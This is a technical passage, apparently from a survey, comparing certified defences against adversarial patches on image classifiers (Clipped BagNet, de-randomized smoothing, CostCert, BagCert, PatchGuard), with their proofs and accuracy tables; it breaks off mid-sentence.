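Clipping does less harm than this on real images, because wrong local predictions usually spread over several classes. ResNet-50 labels most clean ImageNet images correctly even though most of its local predictions are wrong. Its losses from clipping still fit the explanation, since it makes more wrong local predictions on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNette, and a cap of 5 lowers its accuracy by 3.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on ImageNette. Xiang and colleagues counted wrong local predictions only for ResNet-50, so for the BagNets the link between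 rare correct predictions and large logits remains an inference from the accuracy figures.

A cap of 5 is more severe for a network with larger logits, which also weakens the comparison between networks if their logits differ in scale. BagNet-9 may lose more accuracy than ResNet-50 because its evidence is more concentrated, because its logits are larger overall, or both. Setting each network's cap relative to its own clean logits, for instance at their 90th percentile, would make the comparison fairer.

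BagNet-33 kept most of its top-five accuracy when Brendel and Bethge replaced its logits with ones and zeros, so the losses from clipping don't show that bounding local evidence must greatly reduce accuracy. Using only ones and zeros is a harsher restriction than a cap of 5, but a well-chosen threshold removes weak evidence as well as limiting strong evidence, whereas a clip from 0 to 5 only limits strong evidence. Xiang and colleagues never raised the lower bound above 0, so their figures cover only one way of narrowing the range. The tanh clip, centred at 20, is somewhere between the two because it compresses low logits as well as high ones.

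All the networks in the experiment were also trained without a bound on their logits, so nothing in training discouraged them from relying on a few very large ones. A network trained with the bound, like Metzen and Yatsura's, can learn to spread its evidence over more logits. The table therefore shows the accuracy lost by clipping a finished network, which may be more than a network trained with the bound would lose.

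### Clipped BagNet on distorted images

Accuracy on clean test photographs may also overstate how accurate the defence is in practice. A camera captures a printed patch from different angles and in different light, and adds noise to the image. In *Effect of transformations on the success of adversarial attacks*, Kurdenkova, Cherepnina and colleagues (2022) compared Clipped BagNet with ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, under such conditions. Their Clipped BagNet had 33-pixel receptive fields and used the same tanh function. They trained both networks on ten ImageNet classes and tested them on 3,273 images.

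They divided each image into a grid of patch-sized squares and optimised a patch in one square after another until the network misclassified the image. They then distorted the attacked image and classified it again. The distortions were a rotation of up to 10 degrees with some rescaling, a slight change in brightness, random noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the pixel range, and all three together.

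| Distortion | ResNet-18, no patch | Clipped BagNet, no patch | ResNet-18, 32-pixel patch | Clipped BagNet, 32-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 67.5% | 2.7% | 55.5% |
| Rotation and scaling | 69.6% | 63.5% | 61.5% | 60.9% |
| Brightness | 78.7% | 66.8% | 23.6% | 61.6% |
| Noise | 71.5% | 26.2% | 32.4% | 24.6% |
| All together | 62.6% | 26.3% | 56.9% | 25.9% |

Without distortion, the clipped network is far more robust than ResNet-18. Even with a 60-pixel patch, which covers about 7% of the image, its accuracy was 39.8%, against 0.7% for ResNet-18. Rotation weakens the attack so much that ResNet-18 recovers from 2.7% to 61.5%, which removes nearly all of the clipped network's advantage. However, attackers can make a patch that survives rotation by optimising it over many random distortions. Kurdenkova and colleagues describe a method for this but did not use it for these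 patches, so the recovery is little evidence that rotation would protect ResNet-18 from a careful attacker's printed patch.

Even with no patch in the image, noise lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 7.5 percentage points and Clipped BagNet's by 41.3. A second version of Clipped BagNet, which Kurdenkova and colleagues trained with one of PatchGuard's masks, did somewhat better, with 37.3% accuracy under noise, about half of ResNet-18's. They had suspected that models with small receptive fields would perform badly under physical distortions. Clipped BagNet may be more sensitive to noise partly because its receptive fields, 33 pixels wide, contain far fewer pixels over which random errors can cancel out.

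The main comparison did not include an unclipped BagNet under the same distortions, so it cannot separate the effect of clipping from that of the small receptive fields. In a side experiment on 1,000 test images, ResNet-18 with the same tanh function had a clean accuracy of 79.2%, almost the same as without it. Its accuracy stayed above 73% with either noise or a change in brightness, though the table's rows for these two distortions appear to be swapped. Since the tanh function alone does not make a classifier fragile to noise, the weakness comes from BagNet's small receptive fields or from clipping a network that depends on them.

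Kurdenkova and colleagues also tested a weaker attack, from a public software library, that moves the patch to a random place at every optimisation step. With a 32-pixel patch, ResNet-18 had 77.5% accuracy and Clipped BagNet had 65.8%. Clipped BagNet was more accurate only at 60 pixels, by 60.1% to 56.6%. Kurdenkova and colleagues recommend it only when the images are of good quality and the expected attack would greatly reduce an undefended network's accuracy.

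Both of their networks were much less accurate than those of Xiang and colleagues, who reached 94.9% with Clipped BagNet on a different set of ten ImageNet classes. The exact figures may therefore not carry over to better-trained networks. A loss of this size would also limit certified accuracy. The proof compares two images that differ only inside the patch, so any camera noise appears in both. Clipped BagNet correctly labelled 26.2% of the noisy images without a patch, so its certified accuracy on such images could not exceed 26.2% for any patch size.

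## Counting votes: de-randomized smoothing and guarantees for the top k classes

Clipped BagNet limits large local scores after the network has produced them. De-randomized smoothing, Levine and Feizi's defence, counts votes instead of adding scores. In its basic form, it classifies many small views of the image separately, counts each prediction as one vote, and returns the class with the most votes. Each vote has the same weight however confident the classifier is, so each view's evidence for a class lies between 0 and 1 without a clipping function that needs tuning.

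### Votes from blocks and columns

The name "de-randomized smoothing" refers to an earlier, randomized defence against attacks on scattered pixels. It blanks out all but a few randomly chosen pixels, classifies what is left, and repeats this for many such choices. On MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits, its best version kept 45 of the 784 pixels. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose them, so the defence can only try a sample of them, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

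Scattered pixels also work badly against a patch, because every extra pixel is another chance to hit it. In Levine and Feizi's example of a 3 × 3 patch on an 8 × 8 image, a view of four random pixels includes part of the patch 46% of the time, compared with 25% for a 2 × 2 block. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the random-pixel defence certified at most 13.3% of the images against a 5 × 5 patch.

They therefore keep one connected region per view. Block ablation keeps a square s pixels wide, and column ablation keeps a strip s pixels wide and the full height of the image. The region can start at any pixel and wraps around at the image edge. The blanked pixels get a "null" value that no real colour shares, and the network trains on these views. There are few enough views to classify them all, so random sampling is unnecessary. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy from 50.4% with randomly sampled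 columns to 57.4%.

From here on, k is the number of top classes, and Δ is the number of votes a patch can affect. For a patch m pixels wide, Δ is at most m + s − 1 if the votes come from columns and (m + s − 1)² if they come from blocks. The test on totals certifies an image when the gap between the two largest vote counts exceeds 2Δ.

Wider columns show the network more of the image but let the patch touch more of them. These are the results for a 5 × 5 patch on CIFAR-10, whose images give 32 columns each:

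| Column width | Votes the patch can affect | Lead required | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 72.3% | 50.9% |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 83.7% | 57.4% |
| 8 | 12 | 24 | 90.3% | 53.0% |
| 11 | 15 | 30 | 92.2% | 45.9% |

At a width of 11, no more than one of the 32 columns can dissent, and the classifier still certified 45.9% of the images.

Blocks 12 pixels wide did almost as well, with a certified accuracy of 56.1%. Each block keeps about as many pixels as a column 4 pixels wide, and the patch touches a quarter of the views in both cases. But blocks have 1,024 possible positions, compared with 32 for columns, and evaluation took about 28 times as long.

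The main version of the defence lets a view vote for several classes or none. It turns the network's scores for the view into probabilities and counts a vote for every class whose probability reaches a threshold θ. With θ = 0.3, a view can vote for up to three classes, and it abstains if no class reaches 30%. Each class still gets at most one vote per view, so the test stays the same. Abstaining matters on MNIST, where many columns are entirely black, and the threshold raised certified accuracy there from 22.2% to 53.2%. On CIFAR-10, where every strip shows something, the gain was less than one percentage point.

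### Accuracy and cost

On separate test images, the threshold version reached 83.8% clean accuracy and 57.6% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. On MNIST it certified 52.4% of images, compared with 60.4% for Chiang and colleagues' defence. For ImageNet, Levine and Feizi used images 299 pixels wide, 25-pixel columns and a 42-pixel patch. The patch can affect 66 of the 299 columns, so the true class needs a lead of 132 votes. Clean accuracy was 44.6% and certified accuracy was 13.9%.

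Voting certifies more images than the tanh clip. In the comparison by Xiang and colleagues, de-randomized smoothing certified 14.0% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch, while Clipped BagNet certified 7.1%. On CIFAR-10 with a 2.4% patch, de-randomized smoothing certified 56.2% and Clipped BagNet 9.3%. De-randomized smoothing's clean accuracy was 5.1 points lower than Clipped BagNet's on ImageNet and almost the same on CIFAR-10.

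Voting may not account for all of the improvement. A 25 × 299 column contains 7,475 pixels, while BagNet-17's receptive field contains 289. The voting network was also trained to classify columns in isolation, whereas Clipped BagNet adds bounds to its network only after training.

De-randomized smoothing has to run the network once for every view, which means 32 runs for a CIFAR-10 image and 299 for an ImageNet image. BagNet gets all its local scores from a single run. Xiang and colleagues measured 388 milliseconds per ImageNette image for the column classifier and 12 for BagNet-17.

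*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) removes much of this drawback by keeping the column vote but replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer. A transformer cuts the image into small squares and processes them as a list, so it can drop the squares that are completely blank. The table gives the paper's ImageNet results for 19-pixel columns and a 2% patch, with the time for a batch of 1,024 images.

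| Network behind the votes | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 |
| ViT-S, a transformer of similar size | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 |
| ViT-B, a larger transformer | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 |
| ViT-B, a column at every tenth pixel | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 |

The last version is about as fast as Clipped BagNet, which took 3.05 seconds. *MRCert* (2026) still uses 19-pixel columns in one of its baselines, a voting defence.

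### Eleven votes in two orders

The 2Δ test depends only on the totals, so it rejects the row of eleven votes that Xiang and colleagues use against it. Here C is a correct vote, W is a vote for one wrong class, and the patch can corrupt three neighbours:

C C W C C W C C W C C

Every window of three already contains one W, so the correct class still wins by 6 to 5 after any attack.

Now put the same votes in a different order:

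W W W C C C C C C C C

Here the patch can change three correct votes, and the wrong class wins by 6 to 5. Since both rows have the same totals, any test that uses only the totals and correctly rejects the second row must also reject the first. Checking each window separately, as Metzen and Yatsura do, certifies the first row and rejects the second.

The example assumes that the row has two ends. In Levine and Feizi's scheme, the columns wrap around, so a patch near the left edge can touch the last view and the first two. All three are correct votes in the first row, and losing them would change the result. The extra certificates therefore depend on listing every window a patch can reach, including those that cross the edge.

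### Separate caps and a shared budget

Some applications show several guesses, such as a shopping app that lists products matching a photograph. A top-k certificate is a proof that the true class stays among the k highest-scoring classes whatever the patch contains. This guarantee is weaker than the usual one because the patch may still put a wrong class first. To defeat it, the attacker has to make k wrong classes score at least as high as the true class at the same time. This is easier if one corrupted location can raise the scores of several wrong classes at once.

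Clipped BagNet clips each class's score separately, so its bounds allow a corrupted location to score close to 1 for every rival and close to −1 for the true class. For each window, the proof counts the rivals whose highest possible total reaches the true class's lowest possible total. If the count is below k for every window, the true class is certified to stay in the top k. Real pixels may be unable to produce such scores, but the bounds allow an attacker to raise all the counted rivals at once, so the count doesn't overstate the number of rivals that could catch up within those bounds.

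When each view casts one vote, an attacker whose patch touches Δ views has Δ votes to divide among all the rival classes. A proof that compares the true class with one rival at a time does not account for this limit. It allows Δ votes for every rival, which adds up to 999Δ on ImageNet. For k = 1 the guarantee is no weaker, because the attacker needs only one rival to win and would give it every vote. For larger k, the proof fails to certify some images that no patch could break.

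*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* makes the same argument for votes and builds a method, CostCert, on it. The paper names PatchGuard and Clipped BagNet as the only earlier top-k methods against patches that scale to ImageNet, and attributes their weakness to this inflated budget. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) had certified 69.2% top-3 accuracy on ImageNet, but only against changes to five pixels.

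The criticism applies to the vote-counting versions that the paper tests, but not to Clipped BagNet as Zhang and colleagues designed it. That design sums clipped logits, so one location can support every rival class at once, and a proof that assumed the rivals share a budget would be wrong.

### How CostCert works

CostCert uses the column votes and leaves the classifier unchanged. Only the proof is new. For each patch position, it goes through these steps:

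1. Discard every vote the patch can touch, and count the remaining "clean" votes for each class.
2. Count the rivals that already have at least as many clean votes as the true class. Call this number q. If q is k or more, the image fails.
3. Otherwise the attacker needs k − q more rivals to draw level. The cheapest choice is the rivals closest behind the true class. Add up the votes they lack.
4. Compare this sum, the smallest tie cost, with Δ. If it is larger, the attacker cannot afford the change.

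The method certifies an image if it passes at every patch position. Ties count against the true class. The method avoids trying every way to distribute the votes, of which there are about 10⁸⁶ for Δ = 50 and 999 rival classes.

The paper illustrates CostCert with 17 votes: nine for Panda, four for Dog and four for Cat. A patch can touch three views, and in the worst case all three are votes for Panda, which leaves 6, 4 and 4 votes from untouched views. The pairwise test compares Panda with each rival separately. Either Dog or Cat could reach 7 with the attacker's three votes, so the test guarantees only that Panda is in the top three, which is trivial with three classes. CostCert counts the votes needed for both rivals to draw level with Panda. Each needs two more, four in total, and the attacker has only three, so CostCert certifies that Panda stays in the top two.

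CostCert certifies every image that the pairwise test certifies. If fewer than k rivals are within Δ votes of the true class, any group of k rivals includes one that needs more than Δ votes to catch up, so the patch cannot supply enough votes for the whole group.

### Results for the top five classes

The experiments used the ImageNet validation set, the test set of CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. All images were 224 pixels wide, and ViT-B classified columns 19 pixels wide. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image. The masked version uses PatchGuard's mask, which removes the window with the most votes for each class.

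| The true class is in the | Clean accuracy, no mask | Pairwise test | Pairwise test with mask | CostCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top 1 | 70.3% | 41.0% | 43.5% | 41.0% |
| top 2 | 80.2% | 47.2% | 52.5% | 52.8% |
| top 3 | 84.2% | 49.8% | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| top 4 | 86.3% | 51.2% | 60.0% | 63.6% |
| top 5 | 87.7% | 52.1% | 62.2% | 66.4% |

For the top class, CostCert and the pairwise test without a mask give identical figures, as expected from the argument about budgets. The gap grows from zero at k = 1 to 14.3 points at k = 5. Both methods use the same classifier and the same votes, so the whole gap comes from the proof. With the mask, the pairwise test certifies more images than CostCert only at k = 1. The mask also lowers clean accuracy, by 1.4 points at k = 1 and 2.6 points at k = 5.

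On the other two datasets, the top-five results against a 2.4% patch follow the same order. CostCert certified 66.8% of the traffic signs, compared with 48.1% for the pairwise test and 58.4% with the mask. On CIFAR-100, CostCert certified 68.4%, compared with 53.3% for the pairwise test and 63.9% with the mask. After the votes were computed, checking all 50,000 ImageNet images took 1,048 seconds.

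The difference is greatest for large patches. Suppose all n views vote for the true class. After an attack, n − Δ of these votes are left. Under separate caps every rival could reach Δ, so once Δ is at least half of n, all of them could draw level together and the proof guarantees nothing for any k. With a shared budget, k rivals need k(n − Δ) votes between them, and the image passes as long as

Δ < n · k / (k + 1).

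The limit rises from half of the views for k = 1 to two thirds for k = 2 and five sixths for k = 5.

A 96-pixel patch touches 114 of the 224 columns, just over half. At this size, neither pairwise test certified any images, with or without the mask, while CostCert certified between 29.9% and 57.3%, depending on the dataset and on whether k was 5 or 10. For 2,365 ImageNet images, every column voted for the right class. CostCert certified all of these images for k = 2, but the pairwise tests could certify them only for k = 1,000, the total number of classes.

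The pairwise test can also fail at smaller patch sizes. Once the true class has at most Δ clean votes left, the test counts every class with no votes as a threat, and on ImageNet there are hundreds of these. One photograph of a marmot passed all the tests for k = 1 against a 16-pixel patch. Against a 48-pixel patch, the smallest certifiable k was 1,000 with the pairwise test, 7 with the mask and 4 with CostCert.

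CostCert's proof assumes that each view casts one vote, so it does not apply directly to Levine and Feizi's threshold version. With θ = 0.3, a patched view can vote for three rivals at once. The attacker can then add up to 3Δ votes in total and up to Δ for any one class, so for k up to 3 the limit on the total is no tighter than a separate cap of Δ on each rival. Using probabilities instead of votes would keep a shared limit without restricting each view to one class, because the probabilities at each location add up to 1.

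## BagCert: training a network whose local scores are zero or one

BagCert, the defence by Metzen and Yatsura, builds the bound on local evidence into the network before training. The network has small receptive fields and ends in a step function, which outputs 1 for each location and class if the raw score is zero or higher and 0 if it is negative. The classifier then adds up these outputs. As in Levine and Feizi's threshold version, a location can vote for several classes or for none, but BagCert gets all its votes from one run on the whole image, while their version needs one run per view.

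In their conference slides, Metzen and Yatsura describe the step function as a form of clipping that needs no manually set threshold. Clipped BagNet, which adds clipping after training, needs a hand-picked centre and slope. BagCert's cut-off stays at zero, and training shifts each class's raw scores relative to it, which amounts to learning a threshold.

The networks are ResNets with mostly 1 × 1 kernels. For CIFAR-10, the stride is 1 throughout, so the map has one location per pixel (32 × 32). The receptive fields are 5 to 13 pixels wide. With a 7-pixel field, a 5-pixel patch can affect 5 + 7 − 1 = 11 locations in each direction, or 121 of the 1,024. For ImageNet, the map has 56 × 56 locations. With a 17-pixel field, a 32-pixel patch can affect 144 of the 3,136 locations, or 4.6%. The share for BagNet-17 is 5.3%, so the finer map hardly changes the proportion of locations a patch can affect.

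### The worst-case score map

The certificate uses a worst-case score map for each patch position. Outside the affected window, the map keeps the clean scores. Inside it, every location gets 0 for the true class and 1 for every other class. If the true class still wins on all these maps, no patch can change the prediction. The argument works for any monotone aggregation, such as a sum or a median, where raising a class's local scores never lowers its aggregate score.

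For a sum, the comparison becomes the inequality derived earlier, with h − l = 1. Here k is again the number of locations in the affected window. The paper's Condition 3.2 is the window-by-window test:

surviving margin > k, for every window and every rival.

Condition 3.3 is the test on totals:

total margin > 2 × (the largest k of any window), for every rival.

Condition 3.2 uses each window's own size. When the field is 7 pixels wide, a 5-pixel patch in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image touches only 8 × 8 = 64 locations, because the rest of its window lies off the map. The surviving margin there has to exceed 64, compared with 121 for a full window. Condition 3.3 requires a total margin above 242 wherever the patch is.

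Metzen and Yatsura illustrate the two conditions with a one-dimensional image whose numbers happen to match the eleven votes discussed earlier. The total margin of 5 fails Condition 3.3, which requires more than 6. On the worst-case map, the untouched scores have a margin of 4 and the three captured scores contribute −3, which leaves a margin of 1. The image therefore meets Condition 3.2 and is certified.

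Checking each window separately sounds slow. A 5-pixel patch has 28 × 28 = 784 positions in a CIFAR-10 image, and adding up as many as 121 leads for each position and each of nine rivals would take up to about 850,000 additions. The summed-area tables described earlier avoid most of this work. With one table of leads for each rival, the sum over a window is

(entry at the window's bottom right corner) − (entry just left of its bottom row) − (entry just above its right column) + (entry diagonally above its top left corner).

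The last term puts back the area that both subtractions removed. Subtracting the window's sum from the total gives the surviving margin. Doing this for all windows and rivals takes about 28,000 lookups per image. The method needs rectangular windows, which rectangular patches produce in a convolutional network. Metzen and Yatsura found no noticeable difference in running time between the two conditions.

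### Training through a step function

Training adjusts a network's weights using gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change the loss. The step function is flat on both sides of its jump, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives no information about how to adjust the weights. Metzen and Yatsura therefore use the step function to compute the scores, but in the backward pass they replace its gradient with that of the sigmoid, s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1.

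The sigmoid's gradient, s(x)(1 − s(x)), is 0.25 at a raw score of 0, about 0.10 at 2 and below 0.01 at 5, so training mostly adjusts votes that are close to flipping. This substitute gradient is not the true gradient of the loss, but that does not affect the certificate, which uses only the zeros and ones that the finished network produces.

The loss comes from Condition 3.3. Let m be the true class's total margin over its strongest rival. For a window of K locations, the natural loss is 0 if m > 2K and 1 otherwise, but it would tie the network to one patch size. Metzen and Yatsura instead average this loss over window sizes spread uniformly between 0 and a maximum R. An image with a positive margin m passes for every K below m/2, so the share of sizes at which it fails is

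1 − min(m/2, R)/R = 1 − min(m, 2R)/(2R).

Dropping the constants and dividing by the number of locations n gives the loss that the network minimises:

−min(m/n, T), where T = 2R/n.

T is the training margin, which the paper calls M. Until the average lead reaches T, each one-vote increase in the lead lowers the loss by the same amount. Beyond T, increasing the lead doesn't lower the loss any further.

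When the network misclassifies an image, m is negative and the exact share of failures is 1, however large the error. The formula instead extends the same straight line to negative m, so reducing a wrong class's lead still lowers the loss.

The training margin corresponds to a patch size. On CIFAR-10 with a 7-pixel field, T = 0.5 means R = 256, the 16 × 16 window of locations that a 10-pixel patch can touch. T = 0.25 roughly matches a 5-pixel patch. The strongest network against 5-pixel patches nevertheless used T = 0.5. Training for patches larger than those in the test therefore seems to have helped, perhaps because margins are smaller on images outside the training set. A smaller T generally gave higher clean accuracy. A defender who knows which patch sizes are likely could replace the uniform distribution with another one.

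On tasks with many classes, such as ImageNet, training with this loss alone settled early on nearly constant scores at every location and for every class. Metzen and Yatsura added a "one-hot penalty", which is the share of locations voting for the second-placed class minus the share voting for the first. It is 0 for a tie and −1 when one class gets every vote and the others get none. They gave it a weight of 1 on ImageNet and left it out on CIFAR-10.

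A simple case suggests why the penalty helps. If all classes get the same scores, m is 0 and so is the loss. If every location gives a score of 1 to the same wrong class and 0 to the others, the loss is 1. With 1,000 classes, an untrained network's guess is nearly always wrong, so early in training equal scores usually give the lower loss. The penalty removes this advantage by reducing the loss for a unanimous wrong answer to 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for a tie. With T = 0.25, the loss for a unanimous right answer is −0.25 − 1 = −1.25.

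### Step, sigmoid and softmax

The proof only requires scores to be between 0 and 1, so other functions could replace the step function. Metzen and Yatsura tried the sigmoid, applied to each score separately, and softmax, which turns the scores at a location into probabilities that add up to 1. They trained each version five times from different random starting points, stopping each time after 75 passes through the training data.

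All five runs with the step function converged to high clean and certified accuracy. Every softmax run also converged, but to lower accuracy. One sigmoid run nearly matched the step-function runs, but the other four became unstable early and fell to chance accuracy.

Metzen and Yatsura attribute softmax's weaker results to the requirement that the scores at a location add up to 1, which is too strict for small, ambiguous regions. If a region shows fur that could belong to a cat or a dog, the step function can give both classes a score of 1, and so a lead of 1 over trucks and frogs. Softmax has to split the score between them, which cuts that lead to about 0.5. It doesn't limit the attacker in the same way, since a patch may still be able to push a rival's score close to 1 and the true class's score close to 0. Scores that add up to 1 allow tighter guarantees for the top few classes, but they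 reduce accuracy here.

The sigmoid's failures are harder to explain. It has an exact gradient, yet the step function, which is trained with the sigmoid's gradient, trained reliably. Clipped BagNet also uses a sigmoid, since tanh(0.05u − 1), rescaled to run from 0 to 1, equals s(0.1u − 2). The one good run shows that a network with sigmoid scores can work, so the problem seems to be in the training. Metzen and Yatsura think further tuning might fix it, and they kept the step function because it needed none. Five runs of one configuration justify that choice but don't rule out smooth bounds.

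### Accuracy and speed

On CIFAR-10, BagCert with a 7-pixel field labelled 86% of clean images correctly and certified 60% against 5 × 5 patches. Metzen and Yatsura report certifying all 10,000 test images in 43 seconds on one graphics processor, though their timing table gives 40.6 seconds for this field size and 43.2 for a 9-pixel field. Levine and Feizi's block votes took 788 seconds and their column votes took 28.

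On ImageNet, the best network had a 17-pixel receptive field and certified 22.9% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image. Certifying all 50,000 validation images took about seven minutes. *PatchCleanser* reports a clean accuracy of 45.3% for BagCert, a figure that Metzen and Yatsura supplied privately because their code was not available. It also reports certified accuracies of 27.8%, 22.7% and 18.0% for 1%, 2% and 3% patches. The table compares BagCert with earlier defences.

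| Defence | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, certified (2% patch) | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified (2.4% patch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% | 84.2% | 9.3% |
| De-randomized smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% | 83.9% | 56.2% |
| PatchGuard with BagNet | 54.6% | 26.0% | 83.9% | 47.3% |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 22.7% | 86.0% | 60.0% |

BagCert certifies about three times as many ImageNet images as Clipped BagNet and over six times as many CIFAR-10 images. It certifies half of the ImageNet images it labels correctly, compared with one in seven for Clipped BagNet. Training with the bound probably accounts for part of this, but the networks also differ in other ways. A 7-pixel field on CIFAR-10 contains 49 original pixels, whereas BagNet-17's field covers only about nine because the image is enlarged first. Metzen and Yatsura did not isolate the effect of training by also training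 the same network in the ordinary way and clipping it afterwards. On ImageNet, BagCert's clean accuracy is 4.2 points below Clipped BagNet's, so training with the bound did not by itself recover the accuracy lost to small receptive fields.

Metzen and Yatsura reported that BagCert certified more ImageNet images than any earlier defence, but in the table PatchGuard does better on both measures. They took PatchGuard's results from a May 2020 version of its paper, and the table probably uses later results.

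Part of BagCert's certified accuracy comes from the proof alone. Without any change to the network, Condition 3.2 raised it by about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and from 18.9% to 22.9% on ImageNet. Under Condition 3.3, BagCert's trade-off between clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is close to that of Levine and Feizi's block voting, even though the networks and training methods are very different. Metzen and Yatsura suggest that both may be near the best trade-off this condition allows. Two similar curves are weak evidence for such a limit, and on ImageNet, Salman and colleagues later doubled the certified accuracy of column voting by replacing the network that produces the votes.

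### Patches of other sizes and shapes

Because the loss averages over patch sizes, a defender does not need to train a new network for each size. The 7-pixel network with T = 0.5 came close to the best BagCert result at every size tested and still certified some images against 10 × 10 patches, which cover about a tenth of a CIFAR-10 image.

Unlike column votes, BagCert also copes with long, thin patches. Metzen and Yatsura tested patches with an area of 24 pixels in different shapes. BagCert certified at least 40% of images for every shape, while voting over 4-pixel columns certified almost none against patches 24 pixels wide and 1 high, or 12 wide and 2 high. The difference comes from how many votes a patch can affect. The 12 × 2 patch touches 12 + 4 − 1 = 15 of the 32 columns, so the true class needs a lead of more than 30 votes, which requires nearly every column to agree. In BagCert's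 map, the same patch touches 18 × 8 = 144 of 1,024 locations, not many more than the 121 for a 5 × 5 square.

An attacker has no particular reason to choose a square patch, so Metzen and Yatsura do not count column voting as a general defence against patches. Block voting handles other shapes but is slower. BagCert is fast but uses a larger network. Its 7-pixel version has 38 million weights, compared with 11 million for Levine and Feizi's network.

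### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

The worst-case map is calculated as if a patch flips every score in its window. To see how close a real patch comes to this, Metzen and Yatsura attacked their CIFAR-10 networks with 5 × 5 patches. Optimising a patch at each of the 784 positions would have taken too long, so for each image they chose the position and rival class with the smallest surviving margin. They then adjusted the patch's pixels in 100 gradient steps.

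Accuracy under this attack ranged from roughly 60% to 80% across the networks, and certified accuracy from roughly 30% to 60%. Networks with higher clean accuracy were also more accurate under attack, but those with higher certified accuracy were not reliably so. The receptive fields that gave the best accuracy under attack were slightly larger than those that gave the best certified accuracy.

A possible reason is that scores near the window's edge were hard to flip, although the certificate counts all 121 affected locations as lost. With a 7-pixel field, only 9 of these locations have the whole patch in their field. For the 40 locations in the window's outer ring, at most five of the field's 49 pixels belong to the patch.

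With a 13-pixel field, the window grows to 289 locations, and the patch never fills more than 15% of any field. The certificate assumes a much larger loss than before, even though each location has more clean pixels to help it resist the patch. A designer who chooses a network by certified accuracy alone may therefore choose smaller fields than real attacks would justify.

Part of the gap may be due to a weak attack, so its size does not show how loose the proof is. The attack tried only one patch position and one rival class per image, chosen where the proof was weakest, which may not be where the network is weakest. It also had to rely on approximate gradients to get through the step function. Metzen and Yatsura expect that narrowing the gap will take both stronger attacks and tighter proofs.

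### Yatsura's later view

Yatsura's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Efficient Black-Box Robustness Evaluation and Certifying Robustness against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2024), presents BagCert again with the same results. In a survey of the field, Yatsura points out that defences built around one architecture leave other popular networks unprotected, and credits PatchCleanser with solving this problem.

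Yatsura's next defence, Demasked Smoothing, also dropped the special network. It protects segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image. It hides parts of the image, fills the gaps with a separate model, and combines the resulting predictions by a vote at each pixel. It works with existing segmentation models without further training, but even its fastest version took 17 times as long as an ordinary run. *MRCert*, from October 2026, also builds on masking.

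For BagCert, Yatsura suggests learning the size of the receptive fields or replacing the plain sum with PatchGuard's mask. A mask would need its own certificate and a training loss derived from that certificate.

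## PatchGuard: a lower bound of zero, no upper bound, and a mask

A plain sum of local scores needs an upper clip bound, and a tight one reduces accuracy in networks with small receptive fields. PatchGuard keeps only the lower bound, at zero. Before summing the scores for a class, it removes the window of locations that holds the most evidence for that class. Xiang and colleagues published the final version at the USENIX Security conference in August 2021.

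A patch usually needs very large scores, and these all fall within one window, so they are easy to find and remove. If the attacker keeps the scores small enough to escape the mask, they add no more than the mask removes elsewhere.

### The algorithm

PatchGuard does the following for each class:

1. Take the class's local logits and raise every negative one to zero.
2. Add up the evidence in every window the size of the affected window, and find the window with the largest sum.
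3. Remove that window and add up the scores at all the other locations.

PatchGuard predicts the class with the highest remaining total. The removed window can differ between classes. In the first version, from May 2020, Xiang and colleagues searched for a window only for the class with the highest total before removal, and removed that window from every class.

The algorithm also has a threshold T between 0 and 1. It applies the mask only if the highest window holds more than a fraction T of the class's total evidence. By default T = 0, so PatchGuard masks every image without checking whether it contains a patch.

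### The limit on a rival's score

For one rival class and one patch position, let t be the rival's clipped evidence at the locations the patch cannot affect. Let e be the rival's evidence inside the patch's window, which the attacker can make as large as they like, and let e′ be its evidence in the window that the mask removes. The rival's final score is t + e − e′.

With T = 0, the mask removes the highest window, and the patch's window is one of the candidates. Xiang and colleagues go through the possible outcomes:

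- The mask removes exactly the patch's window. Then e′ = e, and the final score is t.
- The mask removes a window that does not overlap the patch's window. That window must hold at least as much evidence, or the mask would have removed the patch's window instead. So e′ ≥ e, and the final score is at most t.
- The mask removes a window that partly overlaps the patch's window. Let q₁ be the evidence in the clean part of the masked window, q₂ the evidence in the overlap, and q₃ the evidence in the part of the patch's window that escapes. Then e = q₂ + q₃ and e′ = q₁ + q₂, so the final score is t + q₃ − q₁. The masked window holds at least as much as the patch's window, so q₃ ≤ q₁, and the final score is again at most t.

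A rival class's final score therefore never exceeds its clean evidence outside the patch, however large the patch makes the scores inside. The attacker can still raise that final score above its value on the clean image, where the mask removes the rival's highest-scoring window. If the patch produces huge scores, the mask covers the patch instead, and that window still counts toward the rival's score.

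### Where the proof needs the lower bound

With T = 0, the limit on rival classes does not depend on the lower bound. It requires only that the mask remove the highest-scoring window, so it would also hold for negative scores.

For the true class, the attacker instead wants to push the total down. The mask doesn't prevent this, because it removes the highest window and leaves the lowest one in the sum. Without a lower bound, a patch could make the true class's score arbitrarily negative at every location it touches. With a lower bound of zero, the patch can at most erase the evidence in its own window.

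The mask then takes a second window from the true class. The masked total is the smallest total that removing any one window can leave, and raising a local score never makes that smaller. The attacker therefore does best by setting every true-class score in the patch's window to zero. The mask removes whichever window then holds the most true-class evidence, and PatchGuard certifies the image if what remains beats every rival's limit. In terms of the surviving margin, the condition is

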